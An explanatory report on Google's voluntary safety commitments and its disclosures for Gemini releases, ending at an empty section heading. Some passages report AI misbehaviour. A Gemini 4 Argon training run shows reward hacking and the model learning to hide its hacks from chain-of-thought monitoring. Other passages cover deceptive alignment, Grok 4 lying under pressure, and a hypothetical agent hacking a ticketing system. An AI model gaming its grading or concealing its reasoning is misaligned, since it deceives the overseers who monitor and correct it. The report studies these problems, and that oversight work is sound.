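# Safety statements by Gemini's leaders and outside scrutiny of Gemini releases

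## What did Google promise to publish about its Gemini models?

Gemini is the family of general-purpose AI models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, develops for the company's search engine, cloud customers and chatbot app. The app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis. Google's own teams test whether a new Gemini model could, for example, help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Outsiders can try the finished model, but they know only what Google publishes about those internal tests. Their ability to check the company's assurances therefore depends on how much it publishes and how soon. In 2023 and 2024, Google joined three sets of voluntary promises about publishing such information: one with the White House, one under a G7 code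 of conduct and one at an AI summit in Seoul.

Three of the five people whose statements and decisions matter most here changed jobs in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chair and became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over the division as senior vice president and now oversees Gemini's development. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left to start an independent public benefit corporation. A Google spokesperson denied that his departure was connected to Hassabis's move, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, has held the title of chief AGI scientist (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Anca Dragan directs AI safety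 and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to *Anca Dragan*, a profile on the website of the research organization FAR.AI.

### Model cards, technical reports and FSF reports

Google reports on its models in three kinds of document. A model card describes one model's intended uses, limitations and safety test results. Some companies call this a system card. A technical report is a longer paper on a whole model family. Google said in April 2025 that it would publish one technical report per family, so a model that joins an existing family may come out without a new report.

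Google DeepMind covers the gravest risks in reports under its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), its own rules for testing models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. These reports give scores, test designs and the reasoning behind each verdict. On its safety page, Google DeepMind directs readers to them for full results and mitigation plans, and to the model cards for summaries. FSF reports don't cover less severe risks, which Google handles under separate policies. Readers interested in those risks have to start with the model card.

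### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind published the first version of the FSF on 17 May 2024 and had reached version 3.1 by 17 April 2026. The company first picks risk domains, the areas where it thinks future models are most likely to cause severe harm. In late 2025 there were four: information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; the automation of machine learning research; and harmful manipulation of people. Misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and escapes their control, had a more exploratory status.

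In each domain, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets one or more critical capability levels (CCLs). A CCL is the minimum capability at which a model would pose a heightened risk of that harm without added safeguards. The company also sets a lower alert threshold as an early warning that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment.

The cybersecurity chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) illustrates the whole procedure. Staff first studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. Working with in-house or outside specialists, they estimated how much each phase of an attack had cost the attackers and how far AI might reduce that cost. A model reaches the CCL in this domain, Cyber Uplift Level 1, when it "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks"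 to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift means help beyond what an attacker would have without the model.

The test consists of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden token. Gemini could run commands, write scripts and search the web, and it had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge. The company counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges in the older of two test sets, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. On two of those 11, it found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. The company's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both without it, and left them in the count.

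That score put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed. Google DeepMind then looked at a newer, harder set of 13 challenges, each simulating an attack from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the CCL. It released the model and kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution. Under the framework, if the evidence cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, the company labels the model as possibly having reached it and adds matching safeguards.

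Readers can follow this reasoning, which is much more informative than a bare "passed", but they cannot reproduce it. The definition of the CCL contains no number, so the verdict depends on expert judgment about what "sufficient" means. The results on the harder challenges, which most influenced the verdict, were preliminary, and Google DeepMind said only that it hoped to give more detail in future. Outside testers also tried the model on cyber tasks, but the company's own cybersecurity team compared their findings with the internal ones and reported that the two agreed. All the outside safety testing used a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind judged, based on its own evaluations, that the final version was not materially more capable.

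Google is not unusual in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers' frameworks, found commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54% in the study, three times the current median.

### The White House commitments, July 2023

Google wrote the FSF and can rewrite it. Google's promises to governments are a firmer standard, at least in that the company did not set it alone.

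Google's earliest promises are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of eight commitments that Google and other AI companies made to the Biden administration. In the first, the companies agreed to have internal and external testers red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make them fail or do harm. In the sixth, they agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial tests of its fitness for deployment. Companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

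The commitments apply only to models "within scope", meaning those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's own PaLM 2. If the frontier means the best models of July 2023, Google has owed the public a report on nearly every major Gemini model since. If the frontier advances with the field, a company owes a report only when its model takes the lead, and not for a very capable model in second place. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, took the narrower reading, that a model must beat the state of the art when it is released. They still concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope, and Google itself had advertised that model as the leader on common benchmarks.

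The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text contains no penalty for breaking them, and binding laws began to appear only in 2025.

### The G7 code, October 2023

Three months later the G7 governments issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code does not list any companies, but Nolan and Kahn report that Google was among those that committed to comply with it.

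The code's scope is wider than that of the White House text. It says developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems", whether or not the new system outperforms its rivals. The reports should cover evaluations of safety, security and human rights risks, and the red-teaming that helped the developer decide whether the system was fit to leave development. They should also be kept up to date and be clear enough for users to interpret the system's output. The code calls for a mix of internal and independent external testing measures at several checkpoints, and "in particular before deployment and placement on the market".

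This obligation is weaker, however, because the G7 governments describe the code as voluntary guidance, and it mostly uses "should". The governments also promised to develop tools for monitoring whether organizations follow the code, in consultation with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles the code builds on.

### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. (TIME has mistakenly dated the summit to February 2024.) Sixteen companies, including Google, signed the commitments, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

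In the preamble, the companies reaffirm much of what some of them had promised the White House, including internal and external red-teaming and public reporting of what models can and cannot do. The preamble defines a "frontier" model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the promises now also cover models that only match them. Three of the eight numbered commitments that follow concern what outsiders get to know.

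- **Commitment I** is about assessment. Companies assess the risks of their frontier models across the models' whole life, starting before they deploy them. In doing so they take test results into account "as appropriate", both their own and those of outsiders such as independent evaluators or their home governments.
- **Commitment VII** is about transparency. Companies provide public transparency on how they carry out commitments I to VI, except where this "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted parties such as their home governments, as appropriate.
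- **Commitment VIII** is about outsiders' involvement. Companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders (the text mentions governments, academics, civil society and the general public) help to assess the risks of their models, to judge whether their safety frameworks are adequate and to check that they keep to them.

Commitment VII has a wide exception. Part of it is hard to object to, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. But the exception also covers commercial secrets, and the company itself weighs these against the public's interest, with no provision for independent review. Sharing the details with a government would make up for some of this, but Google's home government is that of the United States. The clause does not require Google to give anything to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that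 tests advanced models.

### Testing, publishing and saying who tested

People arguing about Gemini often conflate three duties: testing a model before deployment, publishing the results, and saying who outside the company took part in the testing. A company can fulfill any one of these and neglect the other two.

Only the duty to test has a deadline. Both the Seoul commitments and the G7 code call for risk assessment before deployment. Neither unconditionally requires outside testing of every model. The White House commitments have the firmest language on outside testing, with companies promising a red-teaming regime that draws on independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope".

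None of the three texts sets a deadline for publishing results, though one can argue that a deadline is implied. The White House text says reports are needed so that users understand the capabilities and limits of the systems they use, and a report published weeks after people start using a model serves that purpose badly. The tests are also supposed to establish whether a model is fit for deployment, so a company that has done them has results to publish on the day of release. However, the drafters could set a date when they wanted one. The signatories in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France, which is the only calendar deadline in any of these promises. Google had already published the first version of its FSF four days before the Seoul announcement. On the wording alone, a late report does not clearly break a promise, though it defeats much of the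 promise's purpose.

The duty to say who tested a model comes almost entirely from commitment VIII, whose wording is open to dispute. The phrase "if at all" allows a company to involve nobody, provided it says so. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, applies the commitment to each release and counts it as an explicit violation when Google does not state whether governments tested a given model. A company could answer that a general description of its process is enough, since the text does not require the names of testers or a new account for every model. PauseAI's reading seems better when someone has asked directly about a particular model, because a general description cannot tell the public whether a government examined the system they are now using.

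None of the three texts defines "deployment" either. The Seoul signatories defined "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not this word, and the White House commitments refer to "public releases" without saying what counts as one. This matters because Google releases models in stages, labeled experimental, preview and general availability, and the public may be able to use a model at any of them. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind ties its early-warning tests to the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. That phrase would ordinarily include an experimental version open to anyone, but it applies to when the company tests, not when it publishes. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, and it published the model card about three weeks later.

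## What do Gemini's leaders say about safety when a model is released?

Google's leaders vouch for a new Gemini model mostly in launch posts and interviews, when few outsiders have had a chance to test it. Outsiders can check some of their claims. For example, if Hassabis writes that a British government body had early access to a model, that body could contradict him. But hardly anyone outside the company has the earlier test results needed to check a claim that the model is Google's most secure yet.

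### Demis Hassabis

*Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced Gemini 1.0, the first model of the family, on 6 December 2023. Silicon UK's *Google Offers Gemini AI Model To Challenge GPT-4* quoted Google's claims that day that it had built Gemini with "responsibility and safety at its core" and had given it "the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date". The second claim compares Gemini only with Google's own earlier and weaker models, so it doesn't show whether the tests were good enough. A company could truthfully repeat it at every launch by adding a few tests each year.

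Hassabis was more concrete in a launch interview for Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*. Google put Gemini Pro, a mid-sized version, into its chatbot immediately but was still testing Ultra, the largest version. Hassabis said that this was partly "to safety-check it, responsibility-check it". Ultra was not yet available, so part of this claim was easy to confirm. Hassabis also expected the testing to benefit the product by revealing new capabilities and ways to fine-tune the model.

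Google worked with a small number of independent groups on Gemini 1.0, and it later gave outside testers several weeks with a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. These testers could turn the safety filters down or off to see what the underlying model would do.

The superlative had barely changed two years later. Pichai opened *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the launch post of November 2025, with a short note, and Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu signed the main text. They called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and repeated, almost word for word, the 2023 line about the most comprehensive safety evaluations. They also reported three improvements:

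- less sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them whatever they say
- more resistance to prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file in order to hijack the model
- better protection against misuse in cyberattacks

Outsiders can test a released model for all three, but Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu gave no figures for them and did not name the model they were comparing it with. The safety passage is about a hundred words long and contains no test results. Elsewhere in the same post, they gave more than a dozen benchmark scores, several to a tenth of a percentage point.

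The part about outside testers is much better because it names organizations that a journalist or a member of parliament could ask to confirm it. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that Google had given early access to "bodies like the UK AISI" and had obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others. They did not say how long each tester had, what it was allowed to do or what it found, and they referred readers to the model card for more information. The testers examined an earlier version of the model than the one the public received.

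Google launched Gemini 3 without Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that the company was "taking extra time for safety evaluations and input from safety testers" and would open the mode to subscribers of its top-priced plan in the coming weeks. As with the delay to Ultra, outsiders could check at least whether Google kept to its schedule.

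It covered only the first version. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that when Google upgraded Deep Think in early 2026, it published no safety results on the day. According to Mowshowitz, Google eventually said that its framework did not require new tests for the upgrade, but that it had run some anyway and would share them shortly.

Hassabis has sounded far more worried outside of launches. In May 2023 he and Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of rival developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Hassabis backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

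Gemini's leaders can consistently believe that future systems could be catastrophic and that this year's model is safe to sell, since their warnings are about where the whole field is heading and a launch post is about one product. But the warnings raise the standard for the assurances, because someone who believes the stakes are this high has a strong reason to want outsiders to check each step. A launch post with a hundred words on safety and no results gives outsiders very little to check.

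### Shane Legg and Anca Dragan

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah, Flynn and Legg, 2025), posted on 2 April 2025, sets out how Google DeepMind thinks about the safety of much more capable systems. The post introduced *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long paper whose thirty authors include all four who signed the post.

They assumed that AGI "could be here within the coming years". They argued that developers of such a powerful technology have to take even a small possibility of harm seriously and prevent it. They sorted the risks into four areas (misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks) and concentrated on the first two.

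Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. To prevent it, the paper proposes identifying a model's dangerous capabilities and restricting access to them. This includes protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because someone who steals them can bypass the guardrails that Google puts around the model. It also includes using the thresholds in the FSF to set in advance how capable a model must be before it needs stronger security.

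Misalignment is harder, because no human needs to intend the harm. In the example given, someone asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and it hacks into the ticketing system to take seats that other people already occupy. It has done what the user asked, but in a way the user would never have wanted. A more worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a system becomes aware that its goals differ from its instructions and deliberately tries to get around the safety measures.

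Their first defense is better training, which depends on someone being able to tell good answers from bad ones. This gets difficult once a system's abilities exceed those of its judges. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program played its famous Move 37, even expert Go players did not realize how good it was. The paper therefore proposes using AI systems to help humans judge, for instance by debating each other's answers, and then training the model on a wide enough range of situations that its good behavior carries over to new ones.

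The second defense is there because the first may fail. Another AI system, the monitor, checks the model's actions for any that do not fit the developers' goals. The monitor has to detect when its own judgments are uncertain, and it should then block the action or flag it for review. All of this is easier if people can see how a model reaches its decisions, so the paper also describes research on making systems more transparent.

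The authors were candid about the problem and conceded that many challenges remain open. Much of what they wrote concerns what Google DeepMind is "exploring" or "aiming" to do, and very little concerns models that people were already using. The main exception is the statement that "we regularly evaluate our most advanced models, such as Gemini, for potential dangerous capabilities". They also mentioned "valuable collaborations with AI Institutes on safety testing", without naming an institute or a model.

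Eight days earlier, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without publishing a safety report. Dragan and her co-authors did not mention the model, and it would be unfair to read their post as a launch statement, since a paper with thirty authors was surely in preparation long before. Still, without a safety report, the public could not check whether the sentence about regular evaluations held for Google's newest and strongest model. It may well have been true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but "regularly" doesn't commit the company to testing any given model before release or to disclosing the result.

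The paper also described who reviews such questions inside the company. Legg leads an AGI Safety Council, which analyzes risks and makes recommendations. It works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and Helen King, which evaluates research and projects against Google's AI principles. The paper described both councils as advisory and did not mention any power to delay a release. It named two outside organizations, Apollo and Redwood Research, that had advised on the misalignment section of the FSF. Apollo had therefore already advised Google DeepMind when Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu listed it among Gemini 3's independent assessors. This earlier role doesn't discredit Apollo's assessment, but it is relevant to how independent the assessment was.

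### Jeff Dean

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Dean's launch statement for Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026 was about what the model could do. Dean highlighted its result on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, along with other benchmarks, some animations, an urban planning simulation and a heat transfer analysis. The summary includes nothing about safety. In the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, Pichai similarly reported a score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, more than twice that of Gemini 3 Pro, and listed things the model is good for.

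One sentence about one announcement, by a writer who was reviewing the model's performance, is not enough to conclude that Dean was indifferent to safety. A chief scientist may reasonably leave safety to the colleagues who work on it. Google did run the FSF tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and summarized them in the model card, though Mowshowitz thought the summary far too brief for a model that strong. A launch message with no safety claim gives readers no false comfort, but it also gives them no hint that there is a model card to read.

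### Dragan and Popa on Gemini 4 Argon

By the autumn of 2026, Google was publishing model announcements and safety statements in separate posts. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Gemini 4 Argon under his own name in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its successor two weeks later in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Dragan and Popa (2026) published the safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, two hours after the Argon announcement. Raluca Ada Popa, a computer security researcher, had been a core contributor to the 2025 paper on AGI safety. Google also issued a detailed safety report on Argon that month.

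Dragan and Popa's most striking disclosure was a mistake related to how developers train models to reason. In this training, the model is given a task, such as a programming problem, and writes out its reasoning (its "chain of thought") before answering. A grader then scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Models often learn to cheat. For example, a model might write a program that returns the answers the grader's tests check for without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a natural remedy is to deduct points whenever the grader detects it.

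In one training run, Google accidentally applied that penalty to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. A model that wrote down its plan to cheat was then more likely to lose points than one that cheated without writing it down. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it, and the scores didn't show which it had done.

The model became less likely to mention its hacks over the course of training, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The share of hacks it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Language associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common.

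Hacking-related language fell by 61%, but the number of hacks did not fall with it. Someone who judged the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that it had greatly reduced hacking. The model mentioned almost nine in ten of its hacks at the start and nearly two thirds at the end. If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to roughly 46.

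Google compared the run with a similar one from after it had stopped showing the grader the model's reasoning. In that later run, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is decent evidence that the penalty was the cause, though an experiment designed to test this would be stronger. Google analyzed an existing run that was small and not part of any production model. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, and the result does not show that 36.4% of Gemini 4's shortcuts go unmentioned.

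Dragan and Popa gave the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The rule follows from the 2025 plan. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful only as long as the model writes down what it is really doing, and penalizing the reasoning teaches the model not to. Under the rule, a developer gives up one tempting way to train bad plans out of a model and has to tolerate seeing them. The accident also shows that a company can break such a rule unintentionally if nobody notices which parts of a model's output a grader can see. Outsiders cannot see Google's training runs, so they have to take its word that it followed the rule for Argon.

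Dragan and Popa reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, but that in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading. This is more specific than "our most secure model yet", and it includes a result that does not flatter the company. The safety report gives more detail on the reasoning penalty, with enough numbers for readers to debate what they mean. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had offered nothing comparable for Gemini 3, although they did name outside testers in the launch post.

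Even candid statements can only cover what the company knew to test for. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than any current model. As with the accidental penalty, this matters because a model that can shape its reasoning at will is harder to monitor by reading its chain of thought. Cheng writes that nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures it, did not exist yet.

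## What was late or missing for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and how did lawmakers respond?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without any safety results. Over the next three months it published a short model card, a much longer version of the card and a technical report. Meanwhile, journalists, researchers and eventually 60 British parliamentarians questioned whether Google had kept its promises.

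| Date (2025) | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google opens the "experimental" version to the public |
| 2 April | 8 | A spokesperson says testing came first and a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini explains the missing card |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes the first model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds test results for severe risks |
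| 9 May | 45 | Google updates the card for a new version of the model |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | The parliamentarians' letter appears |

### What the first card lacked

Press reports put the first model card at either six or eight pages. The 16 April version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover and seven numbered pages. About two of those pages cover safety. A full-page table compares the model with five competitors on 12 capability benchmarks.

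The safety results are five automated scores, each given as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro. For instance, the rate at which the model broke Google's content rules when answering text prompts fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google did not give the starting rate, so a reader cannot tell whether violations fell from 5% to 1.4% or from 40% to 36.4%. For the severe risks in the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), the card indicates in one line of a list that Google had run the tests, but it gives no results. Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and did not mention outside testers.

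The results arrived on 28 April, in an update that TIME describes as 17 pages long. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has the same number of pages, and more than half of them cover severe risks. Google concluded that the March model had not reached a critical capability level (CCL) in any of four areas:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model gave more detailed and accurate answers than its predecessors, but it did not consistently get a user through the hardest stages of making a weapon.
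- **Cybersecurity.** It solved 4 of 12 hard challenges on a new benchmark of attack skills (Google later put the figure for Gemini 2.5 models at six) and 1 of 13 in an older set.
- **Machine learning research.** On average it achieved roughly 10–30% of what human experts managed on a set of research tasks, though its best attempts beat the human-written reference solution.
- **Deceptive alignment.** It passed 2 of 5 tests of acting without arousing suspicion and 2 of 11 tests of understanding its own situation.

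The cybersecurity result was the most important, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Google thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach the critical capability level itself, and it accelerated work on safeguards. The model had been public for at least 34 days before anyone outside Google could read these findings.

Google also disclosed in the longer card that it used "third party external testers", but it left out their names and findings. The omission matters most for chemical weapons, because Google's own staff gave the model multiple-choice chemistry questions but did not have experts assess its answers to open-ended ones. Google pointed to the outside testers for that assessment, and they did cover chemistry, but Google reported only its internal results.

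Three of the five automated scores changed as well. Google recalculated all five for the same March model with improved tests and warned readers not to compare the new figures with the old. The model's gain fell from 12.6 points to 4.3 for following instructions safely and from 4.2 to 0.8 on image prompts, but rose from 3.6 to 7.0 on text prompts. Google was right to correct the scores, but changes this large suggest that the original three scores were a poor guide to the model's safety.

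### The "experimental" defense

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the company's main explanation to the news site TechCrunch on 3 April. As TIME summarizes it, the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release, though Google had already run safety tests. The company meant to release such models in a limited way, collect feedback and improve them. It would publish a model card at the production launch.

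This argument has some merit. Google replaced the March model with a new version in early May, so parts of a report written for release day would soon have been out of date. A same-day deadline could also lead safety staff to rush their tests.

But the release was not limited, because days before Doshi spoke, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". The danger that a model will help someone break into a computer network depends on who can use it and what safeguards it has, not on whether it is called "experimental". If Google had finished its tests, as Doshi said, it could have published a provisional summary. Google did publish the first model card earlier than Doshi had planned, with a "preview" version before general availability.

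Google consistently said that it tested the model before release, but it was vague about which tests it ran. In the 2 April statement that Nolan and Kahn quote, the spokesperson mentioned two kinds of "pre-release testing" but not the FSF tests for severe risks. Development evaluations track a model during and after training, while assurance evaluations are run by staff outside the model's team and inform the decision to release it.

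In the April card, Google listed the FSF tests among evaluations held "prior to release" but did not specify whether that meant the March release or the April preview. In the May version, Google removed that phrase and explained that testing Gemini 2.0 had already made it confident that the next generation would probably stay below every CCL. The framework allows this reasoning. If one model stays under an alert threshold, the company can assume that models developed before the next round of tests will not reach the CCL. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that assumption, since it crossed an alert threshold without reaching the CCL.

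Google therefore probably ran its ordinary safety tests before 25 March. It may have released the model without finishing the severe-risk tests on it, relying on its predecessor's tests instead. Neither card gives dates that would settle the question.

Google's other defense was its plan to publish one technical report per model family. The report was due after general availability, so the fullest account would come last, after people had used the model for months. Google also decides where a family begins. In the April card, it called Gemini 2.5 Pro "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series" while promising a technical report for "the 2.5 series".

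### What experts objected to

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, gave the most detailed criticism. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes his complaint that the "meager documentation" was a sign of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He thought the missing results suggested that Google had released the model before finishing its safety testing and still had not finished by mid-April. He wrote that Google might instead have a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users.

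The first explanation is plausible for the severe-risk tests but hard to reconcile with Google's statements about the other tests. The second is close to what Doshi had described, but Google had already given the model to its free users. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

Bankston also saw a problem with publishing one report per model family. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, and the result can behave very differently from the original. For the May version, Google repeated some of the cybersecurity tests, but in the other three areas it was already relying on the March results to infer that the new version was unlikely to reach a CCL.

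Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into safety afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which said it had tested the model before releasing it. It works better as a point about disclosure, because an aircraft maker must satisfy a regulator before selling a plane, while Google did not have to show its test results to anyone.

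### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI UK, the campaign group's British branch, published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. The letter had 60 signatories at publication and now has 63: 14 members of the House of Commons, 22 of the House of Lords and 27 of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They come from more than ten parties and include the former defense secretary Des Browne, the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. The group is unusually broad, but it includes only about 2% of the 650 members of the House of Commons.

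The signatories accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They objected to the missing report, to the lack of detail about outside testing in the first card and to Google's refusal to tell journalists whether government bodies had taken part. (They wrote that the card came "a month later", which overstates a delay of 22 days.) They rejected the "experimental" label and argued that a model anyone on the internet can use is "deployed in every meaningful sense". They made three demands:

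1. Google should define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model.
2. It should publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent testers involved and give the exact timing of their tests.

The third demand goes beyond what Google had promised, since the Seoul commitments do not require names or dates. The other two would close the gaps in those commitments that had let Google argue it was complying.

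A Google spokesperson said in a statement to TIME and to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that the company was fulfilling its public commitments. The spokesperson added that Google's models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", as part of their development, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

Google told TIME that the outside experts who had received the model included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and acknowledged that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release. The late sharing with UK AISI undercuts the statement, because few readers would take a check during "development" to mean one that began after the public had the model. A government tester can still find problems after a release, but it can't influence the decision to release. TIME does not report when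 the three companies had access.

Hassabis does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. In July 2026 he called for a US-led watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The proposal shares the parliamentarians' premise that companies should not be the only judges of their own models, though it was not a response to them.

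### Which promises did Google break?

The case against Google is weakest on commitment I of the Seoul text, which is about assessing risks before deployment. PauseAI alleges only that Google violated the commitment's "spirit" by publishing late and leaving outside testing out of the first card. Other commitments cover those disclosure failures. Google's later admission about UK AISI is better evidence, but companies need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and Google says it did its own tests first. PauseAI's verdict is therefore about right. Showing that Google breached the wording would require proof that it had not assessed the model's risks by 25 March, and nobody has produced that proof.

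Google published its results late, though none of its promises set a date. The lack of results on dangerous capabilities in the first model card is a bigger problem, because the White House commitments call for publishing them wherever that is responsible. Google largely corrected this omission on 28 April.

The charge is strongest on Commitment VIII, which covers explaining how outsiders are involved. PauseAI alleges an explicit violation. For the first 34 days after the release, Google published nothing about outside testing of this model, even though Nolan and Kahn had asked directly whether British or American government testers had received it. From 28 April, the company could argue that "third party external testers" was an explanation, though a very thin one. PauseAI reports that the documents Google published up to June still did not name the testers or mention governments. The public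 learned the names from a magazine five months after the release.

### Did rivals do worse?

Other AI companies also published safety reports that were late or thin, or published none. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. In April it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI had stronger ones. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short and thin as Google's first, according to Kahn and Nolan.

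The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) from Elon Musk's company xAI has a "last updated" date of 20 August, so TIME seems to have been wrong when it reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to release a safety report for Grok 4, a model from July. Like Google's first card, xAI's came weeks after the model, unless xAI had posted an earlier version. But it contains scores for hacking and for knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, which Google's first card did not. xAI also reported that Grok 4 gave dishonest answers to 43% of the questions in a test of lying under pressure.

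OpenAI also showed that prompt reporting was possible. It released its o3 and o4-mini models on 16 April, the day Google published its first card, and had a safety report out by the next day.

The comparison shows that Google was not unusually secretive by the standards of 2025. But it is a poor defense against the charge that Google broke a promise, because the Seoul commitments do not depend on what competitors do. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other companies and had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

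### How the British government responded

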